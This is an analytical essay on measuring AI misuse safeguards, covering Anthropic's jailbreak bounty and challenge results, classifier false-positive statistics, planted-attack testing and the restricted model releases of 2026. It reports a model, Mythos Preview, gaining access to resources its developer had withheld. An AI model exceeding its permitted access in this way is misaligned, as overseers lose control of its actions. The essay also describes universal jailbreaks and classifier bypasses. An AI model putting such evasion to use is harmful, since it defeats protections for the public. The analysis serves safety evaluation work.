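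For its first large test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Participants had two months to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

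In February 2025, Anthropic ran a second challenge, open to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reports that four participants answered all eight. One used a universal jailbreak and another used something close to one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the winners as four teams, which received $55,000 in total.

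| | Invited bounty | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got every question answered | none | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | 1 |
| Ordinary traffic the system refused | about 44% | not reported |

The prototype that withstood the invited bounty refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, but the bounty's participants never attacked that version. The paper's two best-known results, no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours and the small increase in refusals, therefore describe different systems. The evidence that the improved version resists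 attack came from automated tests, in which it let through 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for Claude without classifiers.

The results of the two contests are also more consistent than they seem. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate per hour of work, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to one in about 1,600 hours. The public found one in 3,700 hours. So the prototype's result could not rule out that it was more than twice as easy to break as the system the public broke.

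Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the open challenge, and the four winners did so on days six and seven. If Anthropic had run the challenge for only five days, it would have reported that nobody passed every level. Attackers presumably needed the time to learn how the system behaved, although the cash prizes may also have mattered, because Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

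Red-teaming also exposed a fault in how the system acted on the classifiers' decisions. One report in the invited bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its system had kept sending up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair for a study of classifiers, but a criminal could have exploited either kind of failure. The Next Web describes a much larger fault of the same general kind, in which 133 million contractor exchanges bypassed the classifiers.

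### Why the attackers' success rate does not carry over

Payment raises the arrival rate $a$, the share of users who seek harmful help. In the open challenge everyone was supposed to attack, so $a$ was close to 1 by design. If only one member of the public in 100,000 would try, a random group of 339 people has about a 0.3% chance of including an attacker. Anthropic therefore learned far more about weaknesses from 339 volunteers than it would have learned from a preview many times as large. In a follow-up bounty, it again ran a small preview made up of attackers, who tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the classifiers were deployed and could earn up to $25,000.

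Four of the 339 participants won, or about 1%, but that is not a reliable estimate of how many attackers would succeed. Even within the challenge, the rate is doubtful because the participant count seems to leave out anyone who tried and never passed the first level. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as the number of participants.

The contest also made success easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants in the open challenge learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and patched the weakness. On the other hand, the invited bounty paid out once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded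 model's, so participants had little reason to keep improving an attack. Anthropic had chosen these participants partly for their ethical judgement, and a criminal group might have more time, more money or different skills.

An average success rate would be the wrong measure anyway, because attackers can share what they find. If one person in 339 discovers a universal jailbreak and sells it, the other 338 can buy it instead of finding their own. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices, which neither contest measured.

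Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate what their results mean in the real world with a deliberately simple model of a project with many steps. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assumed that every attacker would do as well as their most successful participant, who got full detail on six of the ten questions. In this model, the classifiers cut the chance of completing a 50-step project by a factor of about 100,000.

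The factor of 100,000 depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attacker gets only one attempt at each step. On Sharma and colleagues' figures, an attacker using a guarded model completes an average step 77% of the time. A single independent retry at each step raises this to about 95%, which gives a 6.6% chance of finishing a 50-step project. With the same retry, an attacker using an unguarded model would finish 88% of the time, so the classifiers would reduce the chance of success by a factor of only about 13. The researchers acknowledge that people can recover from some errors, and present their calculation only as an illustration.

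### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed weaknesses in the original design, partly because it judged prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three replacements that all judge an answer together with its prompt. The final version first runs a check on the guarded model's internal activity that uses very little compute, then passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

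Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The universal jailbreaks in the table are the attacks that did so for all eight questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
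|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the two systems were equally weak, the final version would still do this well about 15% of the time. Its testers also spent about 1,736 hours, little more than a third of the time spent in the original bounty. The result suggests that the final version is harder to break than the one it replaced, but doesn't establish it.

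The tests of the two-stage version show most clearly that red-teaming can miss existing weaknesses. Bounty participants sent this version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty then found more than one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A preview whose users were not attacking the filter would have been even less likely to reveal one.

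Counting successful attacks can overstate how much they help a criminal, because an attack can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one successful attack and to 32% under another. This gives them little reassurance, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

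Some people apparently joined the bounty for reasons other than breaking the system, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from participants whose requests the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. Without such a rule, harmless queries from a few people using the free access for homework would have enlarged the denominator and made the system look more secure.

### How often the filter blocks harmless requests

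Every harmless message tests the filter's false-positive rate, so a preview provides plenty of data on that rate even if no user is a criminal. Suppose 3,000 preview users send 100 harmless messages each, and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The developer will see about 300 false alarms. If the messages were independent, its estimate of the rate would fall between 0.089% and 0.111% about 95% of the time. The public's 300,000 chats in the open challenge could not have provided this estimate, because most of them were presumably attacks.

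In practice, a chemist who sets off the filter once will probably do so again. With the within-user similarity of 0.2 from the earlier examples, the 300,000 messages give about as much information as 14,400 independent ones, and the range widens to about 0.05% to 0.15%. If six chemists caused all the false alarms, the estimate would depend mostly on how many chemists happened to join. But even the wider range is narrow enough for a developer to decide whether ordinary users will tolerate the filter.

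Small samples are less useful once a filter rarely blocks ordinary traffic. The original 0.38% increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. A filter with a true block rate of 0.05% would block an average of 2.5 conversations in a sample that size.

Throughout December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the final version of the successor on a much larger sample, real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran in the background and recorded what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. In its summary, Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. The 0.05% covers all queries, including any that deserved a refusal, although real misuse is so rare that this hardly changes the number. The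 87% is more misleading, because it is measured from the 0.38% found in 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the previous generation.

A developer with a popular product can measure a new filter's false positives without a preview by running the filter in the background like this. But the successor's first stage reads the internal activity of the particular model it guards, so if the model is also new, traffic through the old one cannot fully test that stage. The developer has to run the new model on realistic requests, either in a preview or by replaying old conversations.

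Anthropic did some of this tuning in public in 2026. It launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Constantin's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026), users reported that harmless requests were triggering the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

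A preview would have revealed this over-blocking within days, but Anthropic already knew about it and had accepted it. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier took weeks, and Anthropic argues that waiting for this would have kept a useful model from everyone else. Releasing first was defensible because the filter erred by blocking too much, whereas only real misuse would have exposed the errors of a filter that started too loose.

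### Ninety real alarms among a million

A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be excellent for a filter that only blocks messages, but if people must decide which alarms are real, nearly all the alarms they review can be false when harmful messages are rare. Suppose users send a billion messages, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,900, or about a million harmless messages, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real.

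In general, let $b$ be the share of messages that are harmful, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The precision, the share of flagged messages that are real misuse, is

$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

When misuse is very rare, $f$ matters far more than $s$. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add ten real alarms to the 90 but leave the million false alarms. The next table varies the false-positive rate, with the billion messages and the 90% sensitivity held fixed.

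| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 90 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 90 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 90 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.00001% | 100 | 90 | about 1 in 2 |

The second row uses the rate of Anthropic's successor system. For about half of its alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only one in 10 million harmless messages. A preview with 300,000 messages could not confirm a rate that low. It would most likely produce no false alarms, which by the rule of three would show only that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

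Whether a million false alarms is too many depends on how fast they arrive. At two minutes each, they take about 33,000 hours to read, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. A large company could afford that if the billion messages arrive over a year. If a billion arrive every day, it would need more than 4,000 people reading for eight hours a day.

Counting repeated alarms from the same user helps, and Anthropic's investigators look at whole accounts for related reasons. Suppose the billion messages come from 10 million users who send 100 each. If false alarms fell on messages at random, fewer than one harmless user, on average, would set off five or more. Sending only users with five or more alarms to a reviewer would remove nearly all the false alarms while still catching anyone who sent many harmful messages.

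False alarms are not spread randomly across users, though. If one harmless user in 1,000 is a toxicologist whose work keeps setting off the filter, 10,000 toxicologists will reach the rule's five-alarm threshold. A preview can help calibrate this. A representative group of 3,000 would include about three such people, enough for the developer to see that the rule would not work as well as the simple arithmetic implied.

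### Measuring sensitivity with planted attacks

A developer can calculate a filter's sensitivity only from known misuse. In a preview with no misuse, the calculation is zero divided by zero. A few real cases would not help much, because the developer would know only about the ones the filter caught.

In principle, reviewers could find the filter's misses by reading a random sample of the messages it let through. But in the example of a billion messages, the filter misses ten, so reviewers would have to read about 300 million messages to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

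Developers therefore test the filter on known attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty on different versions of the system. About 14% got harmful answers from Claude with its usual safety training and no classifiers, while 0.5% got them from Claude with both classifiers. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Participants had sent many of these prompts after seeing what the classifiers blocked. This made the test easier for the classifiers in one respect, but harder in another because the prompts included the attackers' best attempts to get round them.

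Such a test is usually limited more by how similar its attacks are than by how many there are. If a filter catches 180 of 200 independent attacks, its sensitivity to attacks like those is probably between 85% and 93%. But if the 200 are 20 versions each of ten basic ideas, and the filter catches every version of nine of them, the developer has in effect tested only ten attacks, and the range is 55% to nearly 100%. Cunningham and colleagues addressed part of this problem when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 attack attempts. They used only attempts by people whose material they had kept out of training, so the classifiers had not already learned those attackers' habits.

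Even a careful test measures a filter's sensitivity only to the attacks that red-teamers think of. Before releasing DALL·E 3, OpenAI tested a classifier for sexual images that did far better on red-team examples than on examples from an early trial. A weapons filter could have the same weakness without any trial to reveal it. Real misusers might ask more cautiously than paid attackers and spread their questions over weeks, or they might ask more crudely, in which case the red-team figure would understate the filter's sensitivity.

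The live system may perform worse than the classifier did in the laboratory, as happened with the 128-token fault. Anthropic's continuing bounty covers models already on the market, and one of its stated aims is to test whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. This tests the connections between the system's parts as well as the parts themselves. Planting a few hundred attacks in a small preview could do the same with little effort.

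### Whose harmless messages

A preview measures a filter's false-positive rate on the preview's participants, who may work on very different things from the public. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, on four kinds of harmless material.

| Harmless material | Requests blocked because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
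| Public chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from a graduate-level test (GPQA) | 26% |

The filter was almost 70 times as likely to block a hard chemistry question as an ordinary conversation. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks 3.4% of messages about chemistry and 0.05% of all others, and that chemistry makes up 1% of public traffic. The filter would then wrongly block about 0.08% of public messages. In a preview for life scientists, where a fifth of messages concern chemistry, the rate would be 0.72%, nearly nine times the public rate. In a preview for software companies that never mention chemistry, it would be 0.05%, and the developer would not learn that the filter wrongly blocks chemistry students' questions far more often than other messages.

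A developer can correct for much of the difference between preview and public traffic because a message's subject, unlike the user's intention, is visible. It can measure the filter's false-positive rate for each subject in the preview, then weight the subjects by their share of public traffic. The correction fails for subjects that nobody in the preview raised.

Developers still need to test on real traffic even when they have public collections of chats. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat estimates were of the right order of magnitude, but one was too high by a factor of about 1.4 and the other by about 2.6, so a developer could not have corrected both with a single factor.

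Carefully vetted users can distort a filter's measured false-alarm rate the most, because they may be exempt from blocking. Anthropic exempts some customers from its blocking classifiers after checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and handles information securely. Researchers with a good reason to ask about dangerous biology are obvious candidates for exemption, and they would also set off the most false alarms. If a preview consists largely of such people and the developer counts only blocked requests, the filter will appear to raise almost no false alarms. The developer would have to keep the filter running in the background on exempt users' traffic to see how often it would have stopped them.

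## The restricted releases of 2026

When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026, it gave outside access only to organisations it had vetted, and their version lacked the usual safeguards against using it for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted powerful models that year. Hacking was the main worry each time, and the companies mostly wanted to keep the new abilities away from attackers while defenders repaired their software.

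| What the company restricted | From | Who had access | Main declared purpose | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Early April | About 50 organisations | Give defenders a head start | About 150 more organisations from 2 June; a guarded model of the same class for the public on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | About 20 partners | Meet a request from the US government | The public from 9 July |
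| The most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | A "small group" of testers | Keep them from attackers | The rest of the model for the public on 3 September; these features promised later to vetted defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Members of a programme with over 650 organisations | Give defenders a head start while Google strengthened safeguards | The public from 13 October |

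### Two months' head start

Mythos Preview was far better at attacking software than earlier Claude models. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model built a working attack on one layer of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations and the launch partners could use it only for cybersecurity.

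Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's makers and writing patches now took longer than finding them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its account.

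That criticism is fundamental, because a head start is only useful if defenders repair things during it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. It kept Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group. The repairs were probably far from finished by then, so Anthropic was relying on Fable's safeguards to do what restricted access had done before.

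Anthropic could not have extended the head start indefinitely, because rivals were catching up. In June, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of how well models build attacks, while using about a third as much output. Access also does not help a defender who lacks the staff to use it. Lawfare criticises both Anthropic's narrow access and OpenAI's broader, tiered access for lacking a concrete plan to help the organisations that most need better defences.

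Understanding AI suggests two other reasons for the restriction: Anthropic was short of computing power, and it may have wanted to protect its lead. Either could have affected when Anthropic widened access, so the timing is poor evidence that the company had found the model safe.

Anthropic did learn about Mythos Preview's own faults from limited use. Its staff had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and in some of them the model gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The worst incidents involved earlier versions. These incidents did not require a malicious user, and neither did the failures OpenAI found when its staff used its long-running model.

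### Thirteen days before general release

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government individually approved about 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it keeps useful tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

OpenAI kept the safeguards on and also wanted to know whether legitimate users could still finish their work. Its 20 friendly partners were well suited to testing this. Suppose each partner had 50 people using Sol, and colleagues were as alike as the neighbours in the stove survey ($\rho = 0.2$). Those 1,000 people would provide about as much information as 93 independent users. OpenAI would be almost certain to see a block that affected one user in 20, but would have only a 9% chance of seeing a block that affected one user in 1,000.

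OpenAI does not appear to have published what it learned from these partners. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began the public rollout on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it. The restricted phase had lasted 13 days. If misusers take six months on average to reach the harmful stage, as in the earlier example, only about 7% of them would reach it in that time.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted certain features instead of the whole model. OpenAI had delayed Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, people could use it for defensive tasks such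 as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from building attacks. Trusted members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, would eventually get more access.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra found two previously unknown security flaws during OpenAI's testing and combined them in one attack. OpenAI got this strong evidence of Astra's capabilities without needing a preview. The company acknowledged that its restrictions would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

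Google's restriction was as short as Sol's. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon, but only members of the Fairwind Program had access outside the company. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the program's aim as "a critical head start against cyber threats". More than 650 organisations had joined, though some may not have used Argon. Google was still strengthening its safeguards against hacking and weapons development.

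General release followed 13 days later. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud-security company, had used Argon to find and fix a fault that exposed a master key and gave administrator access. It also reports that outside red-teamers got Argon to help with less than 1% of the biological sub-tasks they tried. Because the red-teamers were paid to attack the model, their result is better evidence about Argon's safeguards than two weeks of incident-free use by defenders could be.

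Google removed the cyber safeguards for Fairwind members, so it could not test those safeguards on them or learn from their reports when a filter wrongly blocked their work. OpenAI's preview of Sol was smaller but better designed to prepare for a public release.

### Why safer previews are less informative

Small size and careful selection are advantages when a preview is meant to limit exposure. In the detection formula's notation, a preview contains $npr$ misusers on average, and the developer records $nprs$ of them. Lowering $n$ or $r$ therefore reduces harm and evidence by the same factor. Only better monitoring, which raises $s$, adds evidence without admitting more misusers.

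Suppose a developer gives 5,000 vetted people access to a model that one in 100,000 public users would misuse, and vetted users are a tenth as likely to misuse it. The preview would include 0.005 misusers on average, compared with 1,000 among 100 million public users. If the developer caught half of all misuse, it would have only a 0.25% chance of recording any during the preview, so the preview would be very safe but reveal almost nothing about public misuse.

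Removing safeguards for the vetted group reduces this advantage. If the public version helps one malicious user in 1,000 and the unguarded version helps every malicious user, public release would lead to one harmful case on average. The preview would lead to 0.005 cases, which is still 200 times safer, if outsiders could not get in. But a few contractors had already used Mythos Preview without permission.

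The companies' published cases for wider release mostly relied on evidence other than a preview without incidents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its case for releasing Astra on attempts to defeat the safeguards, tests of the model's behaviour, simulated coding tasks and continued monitoring. A critic can dispute each of these, but not on the grounds that the cyber testing group was small. The sampling argument would be decisive against a company that treated a preview without incidents as evidence that the public would behave as well.

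### No published misuse of Fable or Mythos, with one exception

Anthropic came closest to citing a lack of incidents as reassurance in its September misuse report. Only one published case, which concerned distillation (copying a model's abilities), involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and cited the safeguards that limit their help with harmful hacking.

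For Mythos, limited access is enough to explain the absence of misuse cases. Even if 100 people used it at each of about 200 partner organisations, there would be only 20,000 users. At a base rate of 1 misuser per 100,000 people, a random group of that size has an 82% chance of containing none, and these users were not a random group. That absence therefore provides little evidence about the safeguards.

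Fable was open to the public, so limited access explains less in its case, but the public had little time with it. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it was available for at most 84 days, or about 31% of the period. It was also unavailable for part of the summer. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reports that Anthropic had to pull back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after action by the US government, and that negotiations were continuing when Sol launched.

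Suppose there were 30 cases spread evenly over those nine months, and that Fable handled a tenth of Claude's traffic while it was available. If people misused it as often as the other models, there would be 0.9 Fable cases on average, and a 40% chance of none. If Fable handled half the traffic, there would be 4.6 on average, and the chance of none would fall to 1%. Finding none would then be good evidence that misuse of Fable was rarer or harder to detect. Investigations also take time, so some cases from the summer might not have been ready for a report in September.

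Some evidence suggests that safeguards mattered, since they had kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. But safeguards do not reduce total misuse if they only move it to another model. Fable's filter diverted biology questions to a weaker model, so a dangerous conversation that began on Fable might have been counted as a case involving the weaker model.

Anthropic may also have missed cases, since its stronger models could help people disguise what they are doing. Distillation, or copying a model, usually takes a very large number of requests, so it is easier to notice than one person asking a few dangerous questions. The one published exception may therefore reflect what Anthropic can detect as much as what people were doing.

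As with a quiet preview, counting refused requests would help distinguish these explanations. Many serious refusals would point to the safeguards, while few would point to short exposure or misusers moving to other models. The count would still leave out attempts that both the filter and the investigators missed.

### Widening access in stages

A developer could also use an exposure limit to gather evidence, by letting in more people each time a group causes no serious trouble. Suppose it starts with 3,000 users and increases the total tenfold at each stage. Assume also that the users are representative of the public, that one in 100,000 of them misuses the model, that the developer catches half of the misuse, and that each stage lasts long enough for misusers to act.

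| Total users so far | Expected misusers | Chance of recording at least one | Upper limit on the rate if none is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 1.5% | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 14% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 78% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 million | 30 | nearly 100% | 1 in 500,000 |

The first stage provides almost no evidence, but the developer will very probably discover the problem before the model reaches 100 million users. If the developer checks its records at the end of each stage and stops when it finds a case, there will be about nine misusers on average, including those it never detects. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once and checking only afterwards would lead to about 1,000 misusers.

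Smaller steps would reduce the harm further. If the developer doubled the number of users each time, the average would fall to about three misusers. But going from 3,000 to 3 million users would take ten increases instead of three. With six weeks at each size, the tenfold schedule would last about six months and the doubling schedule well over a year. Meanwhile, honest users would have to wait, and a rival might release a similar model anyway.

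This approach suits harms that people can repair. A developer that discovers nine small frauds can compensate the victims, improve its monitoring and continue, having avoided hundreds more. After a database theft, the developer can stop the next theft but cannot make the stolen data private again. If a single incident could kill thousands of people, the developer cannot treat the first one as information for the next stage.

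At 50% sensitivity, the first misuser has an even chance of going unnoticed. Staging can still help with catastrophic harms if the developer detects preparations and intervenes before anyone gets hurt. A blocked request can provide early warning, as it did in the chikungunya case. But the developer then needs strong safeguards before the first stage, because a successful attack would reveal their weakness too late to prevent the harm.

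None of the four releases in 2026 followed a schedule like the one in the table. Anthropic expanded Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200, a fourfold increase, but then released Fable to the public. OpenAI took Sol from about 20 partners to a public rollout, and Google took Argon from a programme of several hundred organisations to general availability. For each company, most of the people whose behaviour could have revealed rare misuse therefore gained access at about the same time.

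### Trusted users or closely watched strangers

Staged release originally meant publishing a smaller version of a model before the full one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. For models that stay on a developer's servers, the term now covers almost any narrow release in which the developer looks for problems before widening access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because it can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

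Restricting a model that is barely more capable than those already public does little good, since someone planning harm can use the older ones. Restricting even a more capable model may be unnecessary if the developer has tested its dangerous abilities thoroughly, left a margin for error, built safeguards that withstand attack and monitored use well. This is a good argument against restricting every minor update, but it applied poorly to Mythos Preview because scores on the Firefox test had jumped from under 1% to 72%.

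The argument also assumes that the developer's other safeguards work. Anthropic believed that its classifiers covered its contractors' traffic when they did not. If a developer is likely to make mistakes like this, limiting how many people can exploit them is valuable even if the limited release never reveals them.

A developer can also restrict what people do with a model instead of who gets it. It might delay fine-tuning, extra training that customers can use to change a model's behaviour, including its tendency to refuse. It might also withhold scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Fine-tuning is easier to control because it usually happens on the developer's system. Users can write their own scaffolding, although close monitoring and limits on the number of requests make scaffolding harder to use for harm.

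To learn about misuse, the developer could give fuller access to a few untrusted users and watch them closely. If one person in 1,000 would misuse the model, a preview with 3,000 vetted users, a selection ratio of 0.01 and monitoring that catches half of misuse has a 1.5% chance of recording a case. With 3,000 ordinary users and reviewers who catch 90% of misuse, the chance is 93%. If one person in 100,000 would misuse the model, the chances are 0.015% and 2.7%, respectively.

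A developer can monitor a preview of this size closely. If each person sent 100 messages and each message took two minutes to read, about 42 people working full time could read them all in six weeks. The developer should choose the users by lottery from its existing customers, because inviting applications would attract people who are happy to be watched. Even then, anyone who knows about the monitoring may behave better than usual.

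The developer would also have to accept that some of these people may cause harm. If one in 1,000 would misuse the model, the developer would admit three misusers on average. That may be reasonable for a model that could help with small frauds, if reviewers can intervene quickly, but it would be reckless for an unguarded model that can break into well-protected systems. Anthropic and Google therefore chose users they trusted, so they learned little about everyone else.
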